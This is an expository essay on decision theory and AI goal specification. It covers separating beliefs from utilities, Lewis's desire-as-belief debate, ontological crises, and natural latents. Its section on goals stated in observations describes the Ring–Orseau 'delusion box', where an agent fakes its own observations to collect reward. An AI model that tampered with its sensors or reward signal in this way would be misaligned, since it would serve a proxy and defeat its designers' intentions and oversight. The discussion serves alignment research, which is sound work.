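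This works because a state's probability and utilities affect expected utility only through their product. To get from the first robot to the second, we divide the probability of a block by 13.5 and multiply every utility in that state by 13.5, which leaves each product unchanged. The two probabilities are now 0.4 and about 0.044, which don't add up to one. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. This multiplies every expected utility by 2.25, so the ranking of options stays the same.

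Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the same result is worth different amounts in different states. In the best-known attempt to derive probabilities from choices, Savage (1954) proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Baccelli explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) that these probabilities are unique only under the assumption that utilities are the same in every state.

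Savage intended two of his axioms to secure that assumption. Roughly, they require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible, and to bet on the same event whatever the prize is. The robot with the new goal satisfies both. It prefers short trips whether or not the corridor is blocked, and a larger saving would not change which side it bets on. The axioms would exclude a robot that preferred long trips when the corridor was blocked, but not one that only cared more about trips made when it was blocked. Baccelli argues that no stricter axioms about choices between acts could fix this.

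An observer could give all of Savage's agents the same probabilities, for example by treating every state as equally likely, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities. Even a probability of zero is ambiguous. A robot that never prepares for a flood may be certain that there won't be one, or it may not care what happens if there is.

Baccelli points out that choices reveal much more about goals than about beliefs. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number, so it preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. From either robot's choices, an observer could learn that cutting a trip from 12 minutes to 5 is worth 7/3 as much as cutting it from 5 minutes to 2. If a robot came to care only about arriving within 6 minutes, it would be indifferent between 2 minutes and 5 in every state, and no belief about pallets could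 explain that. An observer can therefore detect some changes of goal from behaviour, but can't separate how likely the agent thinks a state is from how much it cares about what happens there.

Even this conclusion assumes that the agent's probabilities and utilities don't depend on the act it is considering. Both may depend on the act if, for example, an employee can improve the odds of success by working harder but finds the extra effort unpleasant. Baccelli describes an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three different states. If the states have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and utility equals the payment, the act is worth the same as a certain payment of 25. The same is true if the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and utility is the square root of the payment. An observer who may choose a new pair of probabilities and utilities for each act therefore cannot determine either the agent's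 beliefs or its goals.

Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows the agent's utilities. The doctor's decisions, for example, imply an 80% chance that the antibiotic works if a wrong discharge is as bad as a right one is good, but only about a 53% chance if a wrong discharge is half as bad.

### Recovering beliefs from more evidence

Some economists have used richer data to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, considers how often an agent makes each choice with one source of information and with a strictly better one. These frequencies are enough to determine both its beliefs and its utilities. Lu applies the method to biases in hiring, lending and medical advice.

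Lu's approach assumes that the agent is Bayesian and, according to UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), that signals affect its beliefs but not its tastes. The second assumption seems reasonable for a loan officer reading an application. But because it rules out changes of goal, the method can't test whether learning has caused one.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adds an event that the agent doesn't care about once the state is fixed. Suppose a lamp in the corridor is sometimes on and the robots don't care about it. An observer can offer a robot a bet on the lamp that counts only when the corridor is blocked, and learn from it how likely the robot thinks the lamp is to be on in that case. The factor of 13.5 applies to both sides of the bet, so it cancels. Tsakas shows that an observer can work out the agent's beliefs about the states from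 conditional beliefs like this one. The observer must still know that the robot doesn't care about the lamp, which is a fact about its goals.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank gambles that could not exist. One such gamble might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin can't control the weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without these gambles, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the value of "*A* or *B*" is an average:

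$$V(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

(An act can be good news without causing anything good. Broome therefore defends this as a theory of how good prospects are and leaves open whether it is also a theory of how to decide.)

Without the artificial gambles, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities less tightly, even if utilities don't depend on the state. If *P* and *V* represent the agent's preferences, so do

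$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(c\,V(A) + d), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{a\,V(A) + b}{c\,V(A) + d}$$

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that satisfy three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, so that *V′* rises whenever *V* does and the ranking stays the same;
- *cV*(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that its new probability is 1;
- *cV*(*A*) + *d* > 0 for every proposition *A* the agent considers possible, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

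Multiplying the two formulas gives *P′V′* = *P*(*aV* + *b*), because the factor *cV* + *d* cancels. This is why the new values obey the same averaging rule as the old ones.

Suppose a robot will work tomorrow in either the mailroom (*A*) or the annex (*B*). One description of the robot gives each a probability of 0.5, with values of 1 for the mailroom and −1 for the annex. The value of *T* is then 0. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the probabilities become 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the values become 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/0.5 = −2. The robot prefers the mailroom under both descriptions, and the average value is still 0.

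Evidence will not show which description is right. Suppose painters may be in the mailroom tomorrow. If they are, the annex would be better. The table splits each possibility by whether the painters are there and applies the same transformation to every row.

| Tomorrow | *P* | *V* | *P′* | *V′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailroom, with painters there | 0.10 | −1 | 0.05 | −2 |
| Mailroom, without painters | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
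| Annex, with painters in the mailroom | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Annex, without painters | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0.10 | −6 |

If the robot learns that the painters are coming, conditioning removes the second and fourth rows. Under the first description, the mailroom and the annex still have a probability of 0.5 each, but their values are now −1 and 1. Under the second, the mailroom has a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2, and the annex has a probability of 0.75 and a value of 2/3. The robot now prefers the annex under both descriptions.

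The two descriptions give the same ranking after any evidence. This is because, after the agent learns *E*, the value of any proposition *X* is *V*(*X* and *E*) on one description and *V′*(*X* and *E*) on the other, and the second value still rises with the first by the same formula as before.

But the descriptions differ on what the robot has learned. In the first, the painters are no evidence about where the robot will work, since the probability of the mailroom stays at 0.5. In the second, they are strong evidence against the mailroom, whose probability falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Neither description changes the value of any row in the table, so in both the robot has revised its beliefs and kept its goal. An observer could therefore be certain that the goal had not changed without knowing which belief had.

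The ambiguity is smaller than with state-dependent utilities. Two propositions with the same value keep the ratio of their probabilities, since the transformation multiplies both by the same factor. If a coin landing heads would be neither good nor bad news for the robot, its probability for heads does not change. The distortion is limited to matters the agent cares about, but an observer most needs to know the agent's beliefs about those matters.

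### Ways to fix the probabilities

Broome notes that the ambiguity disappears if the agent's values are unlimited in both directions. In the mailroom example, *c* can be 0.5 only because nothing has a value of −2 or lower. If values had no lower limit, any positive *c* would give some very bad proposition a negative probability. If they had no upper limit, any negative *c* would do the same to some very good one. With neither limit, *c* must be 0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and allows only a change in the scale of utility.

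Few artificial agents would meet this condition. The parcel robot's delays could in principle be any length, but no trip can take less than zero minutes, so its utility has an upper limit. Storing each utility in a fixed number of bits also limits how large or small it can be. According to Broome, it isn't clear what is special about preferences that are unbounded in both directions. Such preferences have no best or worst prospect, but the same is true of some bounded preferences.

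An observer could instead compare the proposed probabilities with what happens. If the painters come on many days and the robot works in the mailroom on half of them, the first description is well calibrated and the second is not. Choosing the better-calibrated description is sensible if there is independent reason to think that the agent's beliefs are accurate. It is risky after an unforeseen change, because the agent may not have caught up. Pallets block the corridor on 60% of trips, so an observer who assumed good calibration would conclude that both parcel robots had learned that rate, but the second robot's model still has the old rate of 10%.

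An engineer can avoid these guesses by looking inside the agent and checking what the program does with each number. A number works as a probability if the program uses it to predict observations and revises it when the predictions fail. It works as a utility if the program uses it only to rank outcomes and observations never change it. Checking use is more reliable than trusting labels, because a designer who wanted a cautious robot might have added a safety margin to a table labelled "probabilities" by raising the chance of a block above what the evidence supported.

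The two parcel robots make the same choices now, but the difference in their code can lead to different choices later. Suppose the supplier leaves, the corridor is again blocked on only 10% of trips, and a camera lets both robots see it. If the first robot's estimate of 60% has the weight of ten trips, it will fall below 30% after about 16 more trips, and the robot will return to the corridor. The second robot already expects a block on 10% of trips, so the camera gives it no reason to change its route. Because it counts blocked minutes so heavily, it would return only if its estimate fell below about 3%.

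This doesn't contradict the equivalence between beliefs and state-dependent utilities. To keep matching the first robot's choices, the second would need a utility function in which the weight of a blocked minute depended on the whole record of past trips. We could construct one by the same multiplication and division, but a designer would be unlikely to write it as a goal. Watching an agent learn can therefore be good evidence about which of two simple programs it is running, though it can't rule out every complicated alternative.

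Many agents have no separate tables to inspect. A neural network that turns observations directly into actions may use the same weights for what we would call its beliefs and its goals. If engineers can't separate the two inside the network, they have to rely on its behaviour, which remains ambiguous. Separate storage ensures that conditioning changes the probabilities and leaves the utilities alone, but it doesn't ensure that the utilities express what the designers wanted, or that nothing else in the program can overwrite them.

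### Whether a desire can be a belief

David Lewis argued in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, that a desire is not simply a belief about what is good. If it were, an agent could revise its goals by conditioning on evidence, as it does its other beliefs, and we would not need to separate a change of goal from a change of belief. Lewis defended the view, associated with David Hume, that we act to serve our desires according to our beliefs and that without desires nothing would move us to act.

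The thesis Lewis attacked holds that a rational agent desires *A* exactly as much as it believes that *A* is good. If *Å* is the proposition that *A* is good and values lie between 0 and 1, then

$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A})$$

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out a simpler version of the argument that Lewis published in 1996. With its assumption about value made explicit, it has five steps:

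1. The equation holds whatever the agent has learned.
2. After the agent learns *A*, the equation therefore gives *V<sub>A</sub>*(*A*) = *P*(*Å* | *A*), where *V<sub>A</sub>* is the agent's new value function.
3. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable it is, so *V<sub>A</sub>*(*A*) = *V*(*A*). Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
4. It follows that *P*(*Å* | *A*) = *P*(*Å*), so the truth of *A* is no evidence about whether *A* is good.
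5. An agent can receive evidence that makes this false, so the equation and Invariance can't both hold for every agent that learns by conditioning.

Suppose a resident assigns a probability of 1/2 to the town building a bridge and 1/2 to the bridge being good for the town, and treats these as independent. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of the two is true. This removes the case in which the bridge is neither built nor good and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. The probability that the bridge is good rises to 2/3, so the first step gives the bridge a value of 2/3. But the probability that it is good if the town builds it is still 1/2, which is the value the second and third steps give it.

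Weakening the equation does not help much. Hájek and Pettit note that the two sides can differ greatly in either direction, so the argument also defeats versions in which desire is only close to the belief or proportional to it. Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that moving to causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about, is not an easy way to save the thesis.

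Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the third step. By convention, Jeffrey's theory gives *T* a value of zero, because it is no news that a certain truth is true. Since *T* is equivalent to "*A* or not *A*", its value is

$$V(T) = P(A)\,V(A) + P(\lnot A)\,V(\lnot A) = 0$$

As *P*(*A*) approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so *V*(*A*) must approach zero. Suppose *A* and its negation start with equal probabilities and values of 1 and −1. If the probability of *A* rises to 0.9 and the gap between the values stays at 2, the values become 0.2 and −1.8. Stefánsson and Bradley give the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. She will not be excited to learn that she will survive, but would be devastated to learn that she won't.

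Stefánsson and Bradley's objection seems right about desire in the sense of welcome news, but it is less clear that it helps with a program that stores a fixed utility for each full outcome. When the parcel robot learns that it will take the corridor, the average utility of the outcomes in which it does so stays the same, so Invariance holds automatically. Stefánsson and Bradley say that the ranking of possible worlds need not change when the agent learns something, and that Invariance fails because of where Jeffrey's theory puts zero. They mention that the value of *T* could vary instead, but regard this as a non-standard reading of Jeffrey. In a program with a utility table, the value of *T* usually does vary, and Lewis's argument still appears to apply, so no fixed proposition has a probability that always matches the program's values.

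Campbell (2017) notes in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that critics have generally accepted Lewis's proof, but argues that it depends on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both accept a thesis that implies invariance.

Stefánsson and Bradley also give a reason to reject the original equation that doesn't depend on Invariance. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, so under the equation each rescue has a value close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but no probability can be close to 2. With six friends in the water, the equation would limit your confidence that saving any given one of them would be good to about one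 in six.

The example shows that goodness must come in degrees. The philosopher John Broome had proposed such a view in 1991, called Desire-as-Expectation:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i\,P(G_i \mid A)$$

Here *G<sub>i</sub>* is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. If each rescue adds one unit of goodness, you can be certain that saving one person and saving two are both good, and still value saving two twice as much. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this equation follows from Jeffrey's theory, but only if the content of *G<sub>i</sub>* can change. When the agent learns something and the zero point moves, the same possible world's degree of goodness may change.

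Hájek and Pettit had found a similar way around Lewis's proof. The proof assumes that *Å* is one fixed proposition for every agent at every time, so they let its content depend on the agent's current probabilities and values. Lewis had anticipated this and considered it too easy. If an agent's value for the bridge is 0.5, then "this fair coin will land heads" also has probability 0.5, but that doesn't make it the proposition that the bridge is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that some serious theories of ethics make goodness depend on the agent's attitudes, so the choice of proposition need not be arbitrary.

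In a program with a fixed utility table, *G<sub>i</sub>* can be the set of full outcomes with utility *i*, which makes Broome's equation another way of writing expected utility. The program can be uncertain how good the corridor is, because the trip might take 2 minutes or 12, and it can learn more by looking. But no observation will lead it to conclude that a 12-minute trip is better than a 2-minute one. For that, the designers would have to describe outcomes without fixing how good they are, and specify what would count as evidence of their goodness.

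## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

A fixed table of utilities works only while the agent describes outcomes in the table's terms. The objects, states and variables in those descriptions are the model's ontology, which may change if the agent revises its model deeply enough. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose model is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the agent may no longer have any variable for atoms, so its utility function cannot be computed. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

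Most revisions are milder. The parcel robot's new distinction between mornings and afternoons, for example, did not change its goal. A crisis begins when the old model's terms disappear or stop being well defined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the hardest cases, in which the things we value turn out not to exist in the better model.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that ontology identification covers many different problems that need different methods. One broad group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two other difficulties for a designer who wants an AI to make diamonds. The designer may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even a designer who does know may be unable to identify which parts of the agent's model represent diamonds.

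### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state with some probability, and that state determines the probability of each observation. The old and new models share the same actions and observations.

His method looks for a map *φ* that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states that match it:

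$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find *φ*, he adds a second map *ψ* from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. Suppose we want to predict what an action does in the new model. We could translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and minimizes the total:

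$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here *T<sup>x</sup>* is the matrix of probabilities that action *x* leads from one state to another, *A* is the matrix of probabilities of each observation in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in his paper multiplies matrices whose sizes do not match. This one follows his description in words.)

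In his example, an agent in a corridor believes the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The observations determine how the ends match, because no other place looks like the left end. The second place in the new corridor matches the old second place, since one move left from either leads to the left end. By the same reasoning, the new fourth place matches the old third. The new middle place has no exact counterpart. If it matched the old second place, the old model would wrongly predict that a move left leads to the left end, and if it matched the old third, the model would wrongly predict that a move right leads to the right end. The best compromise is to match it to each with probability one half.

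| New place | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is one step from the right end | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The return map has to send the old second place to the new second place with probability *p* and to the new middle place with probability 1 − *p*. Five of the predictions depend on *p*. Three come out right with a probability proportional to *p*, one with probability 1 − *p*, and one with probability 1 − *p*/2. The best value therefore maximizes *p*³(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2), which gives *p* = (6 − √6)/5, or about 0.71. De Blanc searched by computer from ten random starting points, and his best result was close to this, with 0.715 for *p* and 0.503 and 0.496 for the middle place.

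A goal of standing at the right end carries over to the new corridor as intended, but a goal of standing one step from the right end does not. The fourth place gets a utility of 1, which seems right, but the middle place, just to its left, gets 0.5 although it is two steps from the end. In the old corridor, both neighbours of the target had a utility of 0.

### What structure leaves out

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent's sensors, motors and time steps to stay the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) treats it as a preliminary result about small changes, where the two models are nearly identical in structure. The method always returns a best map, even when that map is very poor. A designer could at least have the agent stop and ask when the mismatch is large.

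A more serious problem comes from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels of their states. Suppose a museum robot's model has one state in which a painting is genuine and another in which it is a perfect copy. The robot cannot tell the two apart by anything it does or observes, but its goal gives a utility of 1 to the genuine painting and 0 to the copy. If the new model has the same two states, a map that matches genuine with genuine and a map that swaps the two both have zero mismatch, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

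The criterion also does not depend on the utility function. It weights every state equally and preserves whatever helps prediction, so it may fail to preserve a distinction that matters little for prediction but is crucial for the goal.

Another drawback of averaging old utilities is that no new state can be rated better than the best old state or worse than the worst. If the parcel robot stores its goal as a table, with −2 for a clear trip and −12 for a blocked one, any translation of this kind will assign −12 or higher to being trapped by the fire door for 30 minutes. With the corridor otherwise averaging 3 minutes, the robot will keep using the corridor until the door closes on more than 22% of trips. A robot that had the same preferences before either discovered the door, but stores its goal as "minus the length of the trip in minutes", assigns −30 to the trap and switches to the yard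 at 7.4%.

An agent can often do without such a search if it keeps a record of how its model changed. When the parcel robot splits "blocked" into "blocked in the morning" and "blocked in the afternoon", it can record that both came from "blocked". De Blanc's method is more useful when the new model was not made by revising the old one, for example when a neural network learned it from scratch.

### Goals stated in observations

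An agent's possible sequences of observations stay the same when its ontology changes, so a utility function over observations never needs translating. AIXI avoids ontological crises in this way because it maximizes a reward that arrives with its observations. The corridor agent could do the same by assigning utility to seeing the corridor's right end, however many places the corridor turned out to have.

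De Blanc objects that designers want an agent to change its environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may manipulate the signal instead. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument for this by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it likes. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and let *r* be the average reward it would earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The box is therefore the better choice once

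$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that could honestly earn 0.8 would use the box if it were more than 83% sure of the box, and it could become almost certain by exploring.

### Goals stated in a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. The designer doesn't know in advance what the model will look like, so the utility function begins as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which an algorithm later matches to something in the model.

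In his main example, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the variable that the sensors don't show. The variables usually follow a predictable pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can also overwrite its own sensor readings.

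The agent would gain nothing by overwriting its sensors, since its utility depends on the hidden variable. It would also lose track of the pattern. With its sensors working, the agent can match the hidden variable every time, because that variable always repeats a value the sensors showed one step earlier. After 100 steps without them, it would match only about 66% of the time. Hibbard admits that this reason for keeping the sensors doesn't apply in an environment without randomness, where an agent that has learned the model no longer needs them.

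The design protects the agent from one kind of self-deception, but it relies on the matching algorithm to resolve the ontological crisis, and Hibbard assumes that algorithm without supplying it. "The variable that the sensors don't show" picks out a single variable only because there is exactly one. If the agent later found evidence of another, the description would fit both. Hibbard accepts that a description may match several things or none. When it matches nothing, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a match appears. Hibbard thinks that designers of agents for the physical world will know enough about it to write descriptions that work. This is plausible for a description of John Smith but less so for one of his health, because doctors' ideas about health have changed more than once.

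### Scoring outcomes in the old model

An agent could also keep its old model solely to evaluate outcomes. It would simulate a plan in the new model, pass the simulated observations to the old model, and apply the old utility function to whatever state the old model inferred. Both models use the same kinds of observations, so the agent would not need a map between their states.

In the corridor, this fails almost at once. In the old model, three moves right from the left end always lead to the right end, but in the real corridor the agent still sees neither end after those moves. The old model gives that observation a probability of zero, so the agent cannot use the model to infer any state from it.

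A different problem arises if the old model allows a 1% chance that a move fails and leaves the agent in place. If the agent walks two moves from the left end to the new middle place, the old model assigns 99% probability to the old third place. If it walks there from the right end, the old model assigns the same probability to the old second place. An agent that wants to be one step from the right end therefore values the same spot at 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the direction it came from. It might walk back to the left end just to approach the middle place from that side.

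### Values without basic states

Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the usual picture of utility, which he calls reductive utility, makes these crises likely. It treats a possible world as a complete physical configuration of the universe, and the utility function as a computable function of such worlds. A goal about tables must therefore include a procedure for finding tables among the particles. Whenever the physical theory of those particles changes, the utility function needs a new domain.

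Demski prefers the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, which assigns values to propositions and does not require complete worlds to exist. An agent can assign a value to "the parcel has arrived" without a theory of what parcels are made of. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from what it senses.

He also thinks utility functions should not have to be computable. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program could calculate the utility of a world in which the button is never pressed, because after any number of days the agent might still press it later. But the agent can assign a probability to eventually pressing the button, and lower that probability as days pass without a press.

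Moving to propositions leaves much of the translation undone. Suppose "the parcel has arrived" has a value of 10, and the agent then learns to distinguish parcels that arrive intact from those that arrive crushed. If 90% arrive intact, the theory requires only that

$$0.9\,V(\text{intact}) + 0.1\,V(\text{crushed}) = 10$$

Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this, and so do 11 and 1. Both pairs preserve the agent's old value, but with the first it doesn't care whether parcels are crushed, and with the second it cares a great deal.

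A review published below Demski's essay contains a related complaint. The reviewer agrees that ontology is a real problem but thinks the theory at best hints at a solution, because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how their values should change with new observations. The reviewer adds that a version of infra-Bayesianism solves the problem without giving up utility functions, although it has its own drawbacks.

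### Caring about ghosts

The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to serve the goals of another whose model is different. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains it in terms of latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that an agent infers but never observes directly. For example, our eyes receive light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of these inferred things, not of the raw observations.

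People also care about the true values of the variables. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is alive and happy wants it to be true, even if she will never find out. An AI that tried to satisfy only a person's estimates of the variables could go badly wrong. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country. She ranks that world lower only if the pictures include evidence of the genocide, so the AI concludes that she objects only to genocides that appear in the news.

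A latent variable may have no true value. Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. It will make bad predictions if it uses his model of the world, but a better model won't contain the ghosts he cares about. Wentworth describes the general problem as one of pointers, meaning that we need to know which things in the world, if any, the variables in a model point to.

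Sometimes the loss is harmless. If the man's utility is the welfare of his family plus the happiness of ghosts, the second term becomes the same for every act, and his other preferences don't change. He stops lighting incense for the ghosts and goes on looking after his children. The case is harder if he values honesty because he believes that his ancestors are watching. Honesty was then only an instrumental goal, and expected utility theory implies that he should give it up when he stops believing. Many people in his position would want to think again before doing so.

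Translating a goal purely by matching variables that play similar roles in the old and new models could produce strange results. Suppose a man wants to please his ancestors' ghosts and judges their moods by the creaking of his floorboards. In a better model of the world, the variable that most closely matches the ghosts' moods may be the dampness of the timber. A machine that relied on this match would pursue the man's goal by drying out his house.

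Ghosts are an extreme case. Trees in many places look alike, and examining one tells you something about the next, so an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to recognize the pattern. Wentworth asks when we can count on agents with different models recognizing the same patterns.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a partial answer. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that the two parts have in common. One agent wants a guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of the other agent's variable, whatever that turns out to be. She has it if Λ meets two conditions:

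- Mediation: once the value of Λ is given, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent.
- Redundancy: *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is temperature. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be measured from any sizeable chunk of it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the details of a distant one.

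The proof uses the fact that both parts carry the information in Λ. Any information they share makes them dependent on each other, and the other agent's variable has to account for all such dependence, so it must contain the information in Λ. The guarantee also fails without this redundancy. The other agent can use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent variable, since *X*<sub>1</sub> trivially accounts for whatever it shares with *X*<sub>2</sub>. If *X*<sub>1</sub> doesn't determine Λ, his model won't contain the information in Λ.

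In an ontological crisis, the two sets of variables belong to the agent's old and new models. If the agent's utility depends only on a natural latent of the old model, the agent can calculate that latent from the new model and keep the same utility function.

Real variables meet the conditions only roughly, so it matters that the theorem tolerates error. If Λ′ is the other agent's variable, the uncertainty that remains about Λ once we know Λ′ is at most

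$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

*H* is entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The first error measures how far the two parts are from independence given Λ′, and the second is the most uncertainty about Λ that can remain after seeing only one of the parts. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The majority in one batch can nearly always be predicted from the other batch, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining. The bias accounts for everything the batches share, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, which is equivalent to being a little over 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no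 question.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions, whereas an agent usually adopts a new model because the old one predicted badly. For example, the old and new models of the corridor predict different observations after three moves to the right. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by applying the conditions only to the observations on which the models agree, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the old model that were right.

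### Whether the things people value are natural

Some concepts probably carry over to a new model of the world. If a camera photographs a desk at noon and at one o'clock, either picture shows whether a parcel arrived that morning, and the two pictures share little other information. The statement "There is a parcel on the desk" should therefore carry over to almost any new model that still predicts the pictures correctly. The same is probably true of statements about other large, lasting objects.

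The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on which observations are available. Suppose the robot can observe only the mailroom shelf, which is always empty after it leaves, and the desk. If 5% of parcels go astray, the empty shelf leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the parcel arrived. The theorem's bound is then at least 0.57 bits, which is more than the total initial uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing.

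Other values look much less promising. As Wentworth points out, a smile may be a grimace. A second look at the same face may not show which it is. A stranger's happiness leaves few traces in the places that most models have to predict, and ghosts leave none anywhere. Redundancy also tends to fail for whatever people try to hide. People who conceal a massacre remove the evidence that would have let someone infer it from each part of the record, but nobody thinks the massacre matters less because it was hidden.

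Wentworth and Lorell offer evidence that concepts converge in practice. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world much as adults do. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognize, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks. This suggests that different learners will agree about dogs and chairs. It is weaker evidence about fairness or dignity, since even people who share a language disagree about them. Wentworth and Lorell do not test whether human values depend on natural latents.

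### Correct translations and choices

A correct translation could be defined as one that keeps the goal's meaning. That meaning could be the preferences the goal expresses, as Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They treat the numbers in a utility function as its form, so two functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they give the same ordering. In the work they discuss, the ordering is often over policies, which can carry over to a new ontology because they depend only on observations and actions.

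But an agent's ranking of policies depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. The parcel robot ranked the corridor above the yard until it learned about the pallets, and a rule that preserved this ranking would have kept it in the corridor. The agent should preserve its ranking of outcomes instead, though the old ranking did not include some of the new outcomes.

The corridor shows why the old goal can't always determine the new one. In a corridor of four places, the third is next to the right end, two steps from the left end, and two thirds of the way along. In a corridor of five, these descriptions no longer all refer to the same place, and the old utility function doesn't specify which one the designer had in mind. The table gives the utility of the two candidate places under each description, and the average utility of pacing back and forth between neighbouring places.

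| Reading of the old goal | Place 3 | Place 4 | Pacing between 3 and 4 | Pacing between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the right end | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two steps from the left end | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two thirds of the way along | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| De Blanc's map | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A designer who remembers why the third place mattered can choose among these readings. If it mattered because there was a socket beside the right end, the first reading is correct. Without such a reason, choosing a reading adds something to the goal.

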